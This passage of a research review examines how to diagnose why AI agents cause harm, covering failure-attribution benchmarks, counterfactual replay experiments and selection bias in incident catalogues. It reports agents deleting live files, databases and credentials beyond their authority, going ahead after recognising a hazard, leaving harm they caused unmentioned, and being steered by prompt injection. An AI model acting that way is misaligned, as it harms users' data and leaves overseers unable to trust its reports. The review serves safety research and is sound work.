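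Scores have risen since. *FALAT* (2026) reports finding the right step in 46.0% of the runs from automatically generated systems and 29.1% of those from systems built by hand. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues reached 47.6% and 34.5% in October 2026 (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*). They tested on half of the runs, so they found the right step in about 30 of 63 and 10 of 29. Those samples are too small for the slight lead over *FALAT* to mean much.

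People reading incident reports can overlook an early error that looks harmless and blame the more conspicuous failed repairs that follow it. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues designed their method to avoid the same mistake. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the later steps trying to recover. The method first scores each step by how far a language model's internal representation of it departs from common patterns. It then assigns part of the suspicion about later steps to the earlier steps they drew on.

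Missing evidence explains some of the low scores. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that the Who&When logs contain what agents wrote but not what they received. They judge that at least 21% of the cases can't be reliably diagnosed from such logs. In their own collection of 220 failed runs, a diagnostic agent found the right step 30% of the time with the full record, and 17% of the time without the inputs and the description of the system. When the agent could rerun parts of the session, it still found the right step only 33% of the time.

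People don't fully agree on the decisive step either. Before discussing their differences, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.64 for agreement on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The answer also depends on a convention. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to a later component if it was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. Under this rule, a reviewing model that approved the command in the shop would be responsible for the lost pictures, even though the agent's prediction error came first.

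A high score can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied simulated customer service, where agents mostly fail by giving up. Annotation rules usually place the decisive step of such a run at its end, so a program that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. The researchers replayed 596 failures and found that only 66 contained an action after which success was impossible. On failures of that kind, which are more like a deleted database, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

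Identifying the step where an agent went wrong doesn't explain why it made that choice. AgentRx, a Microsoft system described in *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), also assigns a category of cause. A model uses the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far to generate conditions that each step should meet. For example, if a tool returned a list of T-shirts, the number of shirts the agent reports to the customer should match the list. AgentRx records each violation with its evidence. A second model uses this record to choose the first error from which the run did not recover and assign it to one of nine categories.

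Of AgentRx's nine failure categories, misinterpretation of a tool's output is the closest to prediction error. Misalignment between the user's intent and the agent's plan is closest to a misread objection, and failure to follow instructions or a plan is closest to instruction disregard. The other six cover invented information, malformed tool calls, missing information from the user, requests that no tool supports, system failures and runs that a safety check blocked. AgentRx has no category for runs that should have been blocked but had no check to block them, so a team that used it to sort mishaps would never count a missing safeguard.

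Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* announced an earlier version, tested on 115 failed runs. The current paper uses 170 and reports these results for the best configurations.

| Type of run | Failed runs | Right step | Right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated retail customer service | 39 | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| Cloud incident handling | 42 | 82.5% | 65.9% |
| Open-ended web and file tasks | 44 | 36.4% | 46.2% |
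| Runs from two earlier collections | 45 | 61.5% | 59.3% |

The incident-handling runs have a median length of only three steps, which makes the right step easier to find. In customer service, AgentRx identified every misinterpreted tool output but only 61% of the misalignments between intent and plan, though these figures come from eight and six runs respectively. Missing information from the user was the true category in a third of the customer-service runs, but AgentRx never identified it, so a count based on its labels would be wrong even if each label came with evidence.

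AgentRx can also label a symptom as the cause. In one web task, an agent based its plan on the false assumption that it had downloaded a document, but AgentRx identified the cause as a safety filter that blocked a much later step. Most runs in these collections are failed tasks rather than harmful acts, so the accuracy may not be the same for harmful acts such as deleting files. At these rates, a model's reading of a log can help a person find the passages to check, but it can't replace the check.

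### When two causes leave the same log

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such agents, warns that even a complete record doesn't establish why a run failed, because the same record may support several causal explanations. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, built artificial cases in which the log was certain to fit more than one explanation. They planted the same fault at either of two places in a simulated workflow, then hid some log fields so that the two logs were identical and the only correct answer was that the origin could not be determined. Two of five language models named a single origin every time, even with a prompt that told them to check whether the evidence was sufficient.

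Zhu and Pu could restore the difference by showing the hidden fields. The five models found the right step in 34% to 97% of cases with the full log, but never without the content of the agents' decisions. When the logs were cut down to fields that fit two common monitoring standards, the models still detected nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. A company can therefore have a log that is good enough to detect mishaps but not to explain them.

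With a real agent, some of the missing information may never have been written down. Suppose the log of the shop's session contains the listing with the arrow, a message about removing stale test files, and the command. An agent that didn't work out where uploads led could have produced this log, and its mistake would be a prediction error. An agent that did work it out could have produced the same log if it judged that the developer wouldn't miss some old pictures and wrote nothing about it. That agent would have misread an objection. A reasoning trace may show which happened, but it can omit the reason for the choice.

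Records of the model's internal activity may contain more information than its text. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far a model's internal states in each run lay from those in successful runs. This distance separated failed runs from successful ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Transcript length scored 0.64, and a comparison of the text scored 0.55. But the distance shows only that a run is unusual, not whether the agent foresaw a loss and accepted it.

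The two agents in the shop differ in how they would have responded if told that the command would delete the live pictures, but a log records only how the agent responded to what it was told. Occasionally, a long session includes a similar test. If the agent had been warned earlier in the day that another folder fed the live shop, and had then left that folder alone, it probably would have spared uploads too had it known what the command would delete. Otherwise, someone has to give the model the same decision again with the warning added.

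## Changing one element at a time to find the cause

An experimenter can give a model the same decision again by freezing a session partway, changing one part of the text the model has received, and letting it choose. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something earlier in its session should run this kind of experiment.

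Wang and colleagues have gone furthest in applying this idea to reported mishaps. Nearly all of their rebuilt incidents, or *replications*, come with a *matched control*, a copy that lacks only the blamed hazard. In the main experiments, which compared the two, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. This is good evidence that the hazards mattered, but it doesn't explain the agents' choices. For example, if the invented shop had no link in its test folder, emptying every subfolder would be harmless whether the agent had overlooked the pictures or thought nobody wanted them. So the researchers also ran experiments that kept the hazard and changed something else.

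### Notes about the hazard

In one set of experiments, five models repeated whole sessions. Each model reran the 7 to 11 replications in which it had caused harm in at least two of three earlier sessions, three to five times per change. Most of these replications involved no attacker. The main change was adding a note after every tool output. The table gives the range across the five models, and its wording is invented to show what each change might look like in the shop.

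| Change | Possible wording in the shop | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note | A remark of the same length about something else | 83% to 98% |
| Note with the hazard | "uploads is a link to a folder elsewhere on the disk" | 58% to 82% |
| Note with the hazard and its consequence | The same, plus "emptying it deletes the live shop's pictures" | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
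| User repeats a rule | "Remember, never touch live files" | 67% to 80% |
| Safe method exists but the task doesn't mention it | A cleanup command that skips links | 67% to 100% |
| Task names the safe method | "Use the cleanup command that skips links" | 17% to 60% |

The neutral note made little difference, so the other notes did not work merely by interrupting the agent. Naming the consequence mattered most for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still caused harm in 58% of sessions when the note gave only the hazard. The model often had the relevant fact but did not act on what followed from it. If the shop's agent has the same problem, a listing tool that shows where links lead would help less than a dry run that counts the live files a command would delete.

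The other models did worse. At least one of them caused harm in 62% of its sessions, even though a note after every tool output spelled out the consequence. Prediction error can't fully explain those sessions unless the model failed to take in the note.

Repeating the user's rule helped much less than naming the consequence, which also fits prediction error. Reminding an agent that live files are off limits does little if it doesn't know that its command will reach them. But the two results are not strictly comparable. Wang and colleagues could repeat a rule only in replications that had one, and they put it in the user's message, whereas the notes naming the consequence followed tool outputs. The position of a sentence can matter a great deal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment with wrong claims in chains of mathematical and logical reasoning. Relabelling a claim's source without changing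 its wording, for example from the model itself to a user or a tool, changed how often the model openly corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Giving the agent a safe method can prevent harm without correcting its mistake. In the Replit replication, for instance, the agent could be told to use a command that runs the tests against a temporary database. It may follow this advice and still not know that the ordinary tests wipe the production data. Similarly, GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in only 16% of sessions once the researchers had removed the pressure from the task, although removing pressure corrects neither the agent's expectations nor its reading of the user's wishes.

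### Facts and alarm in the same sentence

The success of the full warning is weaker evidence for prediction error than it looks, because even an agent that already expected the loss could take the warning as a sign that somebody minds. Suppose the agent in the shop knew that its command would delete the live pictures and assumed that the developer would be glad of the space. If every tool output then ended with a reminder that the command deletes live pictures, the agent might reasonably conclude that she wanted to keep them, and stop because it had corrected a misread objection.

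An agent stopping at the warning is weaker evidence of prediction error if the warning also stops many agents that misread the objection. Suppose, with invented figures, that the warning stops 95% of agents that made a prediction error. If it stops only 10% of those that misread the objection, seeing an agent stop raises the probability of prediction error from 50% to 90%. If it stops 60% of them, the probability rises only to 61%.

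An experiment on older models suggests that caution alone can have a large effect. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 desktop tasks in which the agent should have noticed a problem. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often picked one by its name without reading it and deleted all the files. According to a judging model that agreed with human reviewers 93.75% of the time, agents intended to proceed blindly in 80.8% of tasks on average and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. The researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

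Adding general instructions to consider safety, feasibility and context, and to pause and reflect before each step, lowered Claude Opus 4's rate of blind intentions from 63.3% to 21.1% and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%. The instructions contained no facts about any particular task. Reflection may have led the models to work out the consequences, so this result doesn't prove that warnings work by conveying disapproval. But it does show that comparing a warning with a neutral note of the same length isn't sufficient, because the note lacks the warning's alarm.

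### Choosing the harmful step again

Rerunning whole sessions gives an average for each incident, but two harmful sessions of the same incident can have different causes. Wang and colleagues therefore took 208 harmful sessions, cut each one just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose the next step five times with the text unchanged and five times under each of several single edits. The edits removed the task's request for the harmful step or the pressure to take it, added a warning to the first or the last tool output, repeated the rule in the user's message, removed text from a third party, or added a neutral note.

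An edit counted as removing a cause if three conditions held. Without the edit, the model had to repeat the harm in at least three of five choices. The edit had to at least halve the harm rate, with no overlap between the 95% confidence intervals. A neutral note in the same place could not have the same effect. The last column of the table gives the explanation that each result most resembles.

| Label | Sessions | Edit that removed the harm | Closest explanation |
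|---|---|---|---|
| Task asked for the step | 63 | Removing the request or the pressure | User's mistake, or a request taken as permission |
| Never saw the hazard | 53 | A warning in either tool output | Prediction error |
| Early or late warning not enough | 25 | A warning in only one of the two places | Prediction error |
| Rule needed from the user | 32 | Repeating the rule | Instruction disregard |
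| Followed someone else's text | 34 | Removing text from an attacker or other third party | Outside instructions |
| Saw the hazard, acted anyway | 42 | None | Misread objection, indifference or inattention |
| Rare slip | 14 | None, because the model seldom repeated the step | Slip |

These counts can't be turned into shares of blame because the categories overlap. The first five rows add up to 207 but describe only 118 sessions, 62 of which had more than one cause. The task's request or the unseen hazard was a cause in 94 sessions, and both were causes in 22. In those 22, either removing the request or adding a warning would have prevented the harm. Another 34 of the 208 sessions fit none of the labels.

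With only five choices on each side, an edit meets the threshold for a cause only if harm falls from five out of five to zero. If harm falls only to one, the confidence intervals still overlap. The 118 sessions are therefore probably an undercount. The threshold also inflates the number of agents that "acted anyway". That label requires harm in at least four of the five unedited choices and no edit that meets the threshold. If the model caused harm in exactly four, no edit could meet the threshold, so the session got this label even if a warning prevented the harm every time.

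The choice of models also affects the totals. Differences between models explained only 2% of the variation in harm rates in the main experiments, but the models responded very differently to warnings. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 34 sessions, 15 were labelled "never saw the hazard" and 2 "acted anyway". For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 0 and 22 out of 49. A different selection of models could therefore change which label is more common. It is also unclear how the sessions were selected, since GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of its main sessions but only 34 of its sessions appear in this analysis.

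### How well the labels fit the explanations

The test established that a warning would have stopped the agent, which is not enough to support the label "never saw the hazard." A warning would also stop an agent that had received a tool output showing the hazard and passed over it, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often did. That agent also made a prediction error, but it had the information. The label may also include agents that took the warning as a sign that the user objected.

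In 19 sessions only the earlier warning worked, while in 6 only the later one did. This is puzzling, because a warning just before the harmful step might seem harder to miss. Some of the difference may be chance, given the small number of repeats. The researchers also left the rest of the transcript unchanged when they added the early warning, so the model read a session in which it had apparently received a warning and carried on without mentioning it.

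The 63 sessions in which the task asked for the harmful step fit more than one explanation. The user may have made the mistake, or the agent may have foreseen the loss and taken the request as permission. Removing the request makes the harmful step less likely in both cases.

When repeating a rule removed the harm, the agent had disregarded an instruction it already had. It may have given the rule too little weight, or it may not have realised that the rule covered this command, in which case the reminder could have prompted it to check. The reminder's success is therefore weak evidence about which kind of bad decision the agent made, and the same is true of any other statement of the objection.

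The label "saw the hazard, acted anyway" describes the rerun, in which the researchers inserted the warning. It doesn't show that the agent knew of the hazard in the original session. If the model went ahead after a warning in the last tool output, it may have thought the user would accept the loss, disregarded the user's wishes, or failed to connect the warning with its next command.

Experiments with computer-use agents, which operate programs through the screen, provide clearer examples of foresight. Shayegani and colleagues asked agents to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, which lets every user of the machine read and change them. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly warned that this was insecure and recommended a safer setting, but then typed the command with 777. Claude Sonnet 4 described a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk as unsafe and unrealistic,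 but continued, writing that the user had requested it. If that was its real reason, it put the user's order above its own judgement of what would serve the user, which is closer to a misread objection than to indifference.

*SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a fact about a person made the requested action harmful. In three versions, the agent had to pass a page containing this fact before confirming the action. Server logs showed that the DeepSeek agents received the page in every run, but 39% to 87% of runs still ended in the harmful confirmation, depending on where the fact appeared. When the fact was instead in an email that the task didn't require them to read, agents seldom opened it and usually went ahead. They opened it in nine runs and stopped in eight of them. A DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on opened the email in 48% of runs, and caused harm in 14% of those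 runs and 88% of the others. Lack of information explains the harm well when the agent hadn't opened the email, but hardly at all when it had received the page, so an investigator should not assume that agents typically act without the relevant fact or that they typically act despite having received it.

### Limits that the user left unstated

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at how agents infer what a user would object to. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and .env.old, the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

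The researchers wrote 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph on what the user had consented to. They ran both in Claude Code with three models and counted the runs in which the agent went beyond its authority.

| Model | With the consent paragraph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

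The agents could evidently stay within a limit when someone stated it, but the size of the effect is less certain. With a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the paragraph was only 6.6%. When the researchers also varied other features of the tasks, such as the style of the request and the number of distracting files, the effect on GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

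Qu and colleagues treat these failures as mistakes about authorisation, which would make them misread objections. Their experiment can't establish that, because a stated limit should also stop an agent that made a prediction error. An agent that assumed .env.old was a stale file was wrong about what the deletion would destroy. To find out whether it had also misjudged the user, the researchers would need a third version of the task that revealed the file's contents and left out the consent paragraph.

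They also compared four agent programs on a larger set of 500 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a program that tends to ask before continuing. This shows that the same model can look reckless or careful depending on the software around it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking, because Claude Code ran without its permission checks in this test and the programs differ in other ways. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agent programs and five models. Its method searches for tasks that provoke such behaviour, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in everyday work.

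### A comparison that would separate the mistakes

None of these experiments varied the consequence, the objection and the alarm separately. A better design would cut off a harmful session at the same point in every run and add one of the following lines there, all of equal length.

| Added line | Possible wording in the shop | Agents it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm about something trivial | "Warning: this command also deletes 12 temporary files" | Those that respond to any warning |
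| Consequence without alarm | "Dry run: 640 files, 212 of them served by the live shop" | Those that made a prediction error |
| Objection without the consequence | "The developer wants to keep everything in uploads" | Those that made either mistake |
| Consequence and objection | Both of the last two lines | All except those that give the objection no weight or miss the message |

The trivial warning would replace the neutral note as the baseline. If it stopped the agent as often as the true warning had, the agent was responding to the alarm itself rather than to what the warning said. If the dry run stopped the agent and the trivial warning didn't, prediction error would be the better explanation. An agent that ignored the dry run but stopped at the objection would have misjudged the user, although it might also have failed to foresee the loss in the original session.

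An experimenter could test what the agent had foreseen by questioning separate copies of the session, frozen before the harmful step. The experimenter would ask one copy which files the next command will delete, and another whether the developer would mind losing the pictures. The questions must go to copies because asking the agent about deleted files could make it more careful. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) uses a similar division, testing separately whether an agent knows about a risk in general, recognises it in a particular case, and avoids the risky action. A wrong prediction would support prediction error as the cause. A correct one would show only that the model could work out the consequence when asked, not that it did so before acting.

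An indifferent agent and an inattentive one would still look alike, since either could answer both questions correctly and then delete the pictures. Requiring the agent to write down the effect of each command before issuing it would help distinguish them. If this stopped the deletion, the agent had probably failed to use what it knew. If the agent wrote that the command would delete the live pictures, acknowledged that the developer wanted them, and ran it anyway, inattention would be an unlikely explanation.

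Such an experiment would need more than five choices per version. With 20, a fall from 18 harmful choices to 9 would separate the confidence intervals, so the experiment could detect partial effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also move the same sentence between a tool output and the user's message, to check whether the agent was responding to its content or its source.

### Changing the safeguard instead

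To test for a missing safeguard, an investigator keeps the agent's decision the same and changes the software that carries it out. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a program that does this. It records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision in a session, and can later replay some of the recorded outputs while running new code for the remaining steps. In the shop's case, it could reissue the recorded deletion command in a sandbox to check whether a new rule against following links blocked it.

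They tried the method on six small incidents they had built with simulated model outputs. In one, a tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, in response to a request to sell about $1,000 worth. A cap on the value of a trade blocked the recorded order. In all six cases, the unguarded code failed the test and the repaired version passed. They also made 192 small changes to the guards, and the test caught every one that would have let the recorded action through. But each recording contains only one input, so passing the test doesn't show that a guard would catch a slightly different command. And because the model's output is fixed, the test can't show why a model chose the action.

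Even when no model is involved, an experimenter can restore a session incorrectly and not notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 points and made five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but at 9 of the 24 points they behaved differently from the original run. When tools failed at random more often, the number rose to 20. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Saving that position removed the differences. The final scores were the same either way, so an experimenter who checked only the outcome would have missed the problem.

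Wang and colleagues tested safeguards with models that made their own decisions. In one replication, the user approved a tool, and its maker later changed the tool's description to something malicious. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it applied to a digital fingerprint of the description, which the program checked at each call. The fingerprint check prevented harm in these sessions without improving the model's understanding of the tool.

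Asking a simulated user for confirmation prevented all harm, but this result is equally uninformative about the agent's mistake, because the user refused every deletion outside the task, whatever the reason for it. The amount of work left unfinished as a result varied by model.

| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 94 of 234 (40%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
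| GPT-5.6-sol | 143 of 250 (57%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 154 of 234 (66%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 120 of 234 (51%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 134 of 234 (57%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |

Only GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of its tasks, perhaps because it stopped to wait for an answer or the user refused a step the task needed. The higher rates for the other four don't show that confirmation helps agents complete tasks, since the two columns cover different sets of replications.

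Real users are also far less reliable than the simulated one. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it reported that users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, but a user can share the agent's mistake, as Alexey Grigorev did when he let Terraform's destroy command run.

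## How publicity skews the record of causes

An experiment can show why a model empties a folder in one rebuilt incident, but not how often agents make that mistake in ordinary use. Counting published incidents by cause gives a distorted answer because of *selection bias*, which arises here because some kinds of incident are more likely than others to be published. Suppose the public hears about one prediction error in 200 but only one misread objection in 2,000. Most published incidents could then be prediction errors even if agents misread objections more often.

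### From the loss to the catalogue

In the hypothetical shop, the agent has emptied the uploads folder and the live pages have lost their pictures. For this to enter an incident catalogue, the developer has to notice the loss, trace it to the agent and report it publicly. Other people then have to repeat her story, and a cataloguer has to find it.

Many losses are harder to notice than blank product pages. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of bug reports about coding tools, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and duplicated several other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. If the mistake had been a tenth as expensive, it might have gone unnoticed for years.

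Agents often fail to mention the harm they cause, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did in 57% of its harmful sessions in the rebuilt incidents. This could affect some causes more than others. An agent that made a prediction error has no information about the loss to report, whereas one that misread an objection may report that it freed some space by deleting old pictures. Users might therefore notice misread objections sooner, which would skew the record in the opposite direction from the example above, but this is conjecture.

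The victim may also not know that an agent was involved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, cites an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. That member had no connection with the agent or its user and could easily have blamed a clerical error. People can also add incidents to the record by wrongly blaming an agent, as when a developer blamed Claude Code for a bug in a tool he had written.

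Some people who know what happened keep quiet. A user who approved the command that caused the damage may be embarrassed, and a company may not want its customers to hear about it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that failures caught inside organisations rarely appear in public records. People may also complain more readily when an agent broke a clear rule than when their own request was careless, in which case the record would overrepresent disregarded instructions and underrepresent user mistakes. Testing this would require information about unreported incidents.

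Cataloguers also filter the record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists an event only if its compilers could open a page that supported it and copy out a quotation as evidence. They set aside 52 leads that failed this test. They also searched in English. The Reddit post about the 48,218 deleted files has disappeared, so a catalogue with the same evidence rule would have to rely on the press accounts.

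Even catalogues that draw on similar news miss many of each other's entries. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in the AIAAIC Repository and 16 in the AI Incident Database, but only six appeared in both. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many animals live in an area. If the second collection were a random draw from all such incidents, the total would be about 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53, compared with the 30 that the two collections hold together. But a famous incident is likely to enter both collections, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Unpublished incidents could not have entered either collection, so the overlap provides no information about how many there were. Kumar and colleagues give the same warning about duplicates among their own sources.

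### What helps a story spread

The best-known mishaps tend to involve a large loss that looked permanent, an apology that suits a headline, or a victim or brand that readers recognise. Journalists put the PocketOS agent's confession and Summer Yue's job at Meta in their headlines, so they evidently expected these details to attract readers. We don't know whether the details made the stories spread, because nobody has compared these stories with similar mishaps that few people read about.

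There is slightly better evidence about how publicity affects the kinds of loss reported. Data loss was a consequence in 170 of the 547 failures (31%) that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed from bug reports, which don't depend on public interest. It was the harm in 32 of the 72 real-world incidents (44%) that Wang and colleagues compiled from reports found on the web. This difference would be expected if lost data makes a better story than a broken system. But the comparison is weak because the bug reports cover only coding tools, the web reports cover ten kinds of use, and the two teams labelled consequences differently.

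A loss doesn't have to be permanent to attract publicity. SaaStr and PocketOS both recovered most or all of their data, but their founders' stories were already public by then. Even a small loss can attract attention if the person affected can reach many readers. The AIAAIC Repository includes the case of a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and the agent bought a dozen for about $31. Many other users may have received groceries they hadn't ordered, but few could have reached as many readers. The story may also have spread because shopping agents were new.

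A feature that attracts publicity skews the count of causes only if it is more common with one cause than another. A victim's fame probably doesn't skew the count, since any kind of mistake can affect well-known people. An agent's apology may not either, because agents apologise whatever caused the harm. The size of the loss is a greater concern. An agent that wrongly believes it is working on a test copy has no reason to be careful and can destroy everything within reach, whereas one that knows the data is live may delete only what it thinks the user would want deleted. If this is right, prediction errors attract more publicity, but that remains conjecture until someone records both the size and the cause of many losses that never became news.

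### How 40% becomes 87%

Suppose, with invented figures, that agents cause harm 10,000 times in a year. In 4,000 cases the agent made a prediction error, and in 6,000 it misread an objection. The public hears about 0.5% of the prediction errors, which gives 20 stories, and about 0.05% of the misread objections, which gives 3. Prediction errors caused 40% of the cases but account for 20 of the 23 stories, or 87%.

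The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

published odds = true odds × (publicity rate for prediction errors / publicity rate for misread objections).

The true odds that a mishap came from a prediction error are 4,000 to 6,000, or 0.67. Prediction errors are ten times as likely to become public, so the published odds are 6.7, or 20 to 3. Collecting more stories makes this wrong figure look more precise but doesn't correct it. Ten such years would produce about 200 stories of prediction errors and 30 of the other kind, so the share of prediction errors would still be 87%.

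If we knew the ratio of the two publicity rates, we could divide by it to recover the true share. The table shows the share that the same 23 stories would imply under different ratios.

| How often prediction errors become public, compared with misread objections | True share of prediction errors |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 93% |
| Equally often | 87% |
| 5 times as often | 57% |
| 10 times as often | 40% |
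| 20 times as often | 25% |

An investigator cannot tell from the stories which row is correct. To measure the ratio, the investigator would need a large random sample of harmful sessions, both public and unpublished, and would have to establish the cause of each one and check whether it had been reported. At a publicity rate of 0.05%, the sample would need about 6,000 misread objections to include three that became stories. The investigator would then know the causes of thousands of unpublished incidents and would not need to correct a count of 23.

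A partial remedy is to compare incidents with similar losses, for instance by counting causes only among deletions of whole production databases. If publicity depended only on the size of the loss, each cause's share within that group would be right. The shares would still be wrong if publicity also depended on whether the agent was quotable or the company was famous. The method would also provide almost no information about small losses, which are seldom publicly reported.

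Trends are just as hard to interpret. In the catalogue of Wang and colleagues, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Calculating rates would require the *denominator*, the total number of agent sessions, harmful or not. If people ran eight times as many sessions in the 2026 period as in 2025, incidents without an attacker became rarer per session. Reporters may also have become quicker to write about agents after the first few famous deletions.

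### The checks that worked

When a safeguard works, it prevents the harm, so there is no story to report. A record of completed harms therefore contains only cases in which safeguards were absent or failed.

Suppose agents issue 1,000 dangerous commands. Of these, 900 go through a check that stops 95% of them, and 100 go through no check. The check stops 855 commands and lets 45 through, so 145 commands do damage. All 145 involve an absent or failed safeguard, but that would be true however good the check was, so it doesn't explain what causes agent mishaps. The check also looks poor if judged by these cases alone, because it was in place for 31% of them. Only someone with logs of the stopped commands can see that it worked 855 times out of 900.

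Checks can also change which bad decisions reach the public. Suppose the shop's agent knows what the uploads folder contains and asks the developer for permission to delete 212 live pictures to save space. She refuses, so the misread objection never becomes public. If the agent instead asks to empty the subfolders of test-data, she agrees because she shares its prediction error. When users confirm each action, prediction errors should therefore make up a larger share of completed harms than of the agents' bad decisions. The effect depends on what the permission request says, since a count of the live files would have alerted her in the second case too.

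### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues are unusually explicit about what public incidents can't show. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, for events disclosed since 2022. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records when they froze the registry in early September 2026. They also separated "realised" harm, which a real person or company suffered, from harm that someone had only shown to be possible. Which category an event falls into depends almost entirely on how it became public.

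| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. That share mostly reflects who publishes, not how dangerous agents are. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Without that site, the share is 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it is 67 of 166, or 40%. Kumar and colleagues use the 40% figure to show how strongly the result depends on a few publishers, not as a better estimate.

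In 38 of the registry's 92 failures without an adversary, a generative AI system took the harmful action. These are the relevant cases for counting prediction errors and misread objections. Another 44 involved machines that drive or move by themselves without generative AI, and in the remaining 10 the AI system didn't take the harmful action itself. Of the 38, 34 caused realised harm. The near absence of harmless failures is a sign of selection, since people have little reason to report a mistake that hurts nobody.

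The registry has even less information about missing safeguards. For 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources contain no information on what happened to any control. Kumar and colleagues treat these outcomes as unknown and leave the outcomes of controls out of their statistics. Counting those records as cases with no safeguard would imply that at least 80% of the events lacked one, but reporters may not have asked. The researchers add that people seldom report controls that work.

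The records also give little basis for judging whether approval steps prevent harm. Among the 336 records, realised harm occurred in 8% of those about agents that had to ask for approval and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. However, only 25 records concern agents that had to ask, and 23 of those came from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, which rarely involve realised harm whatever the agent's permissions. The other two came from real use, and both involved realised harm.

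The registry has other limits as a source for counting causes. It counts a campaign or a widespread fault once, however many people it harmed, so a single prediction error repeated on thousands of computers would count the same as one spoiled holiday booking. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't measure whether two people would independently agree. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells products for securing agents, which gives it an interest in which failures look common.

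### ROGUE-AI's catalogue

Wang and colleagues catalogued 253 incident reports, which they used as the starting point for ROGUE-AI, their system for rebuilding incidents. When they checked the reports, they had to correct 76 (30%), and two conflicted with their sources. Such checks remove errors from published reports but can't add incidents that were never made public.

They then kept 199 incidents in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm, and which they could verify and could reproduce without training a model. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products. The rest came from companies' own evaluations and reports on attack campaigns.

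The two main groups of incidents have very different causes. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 real-world harms, compared with 1 of the 89 demonstrations. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, accounts for 76 of the demonstrations but only two of the real-world harms. Counting all 199 incidents together makes prompt injection look like the leading cause, at 41%, because security researchers look for attacks and publish them.

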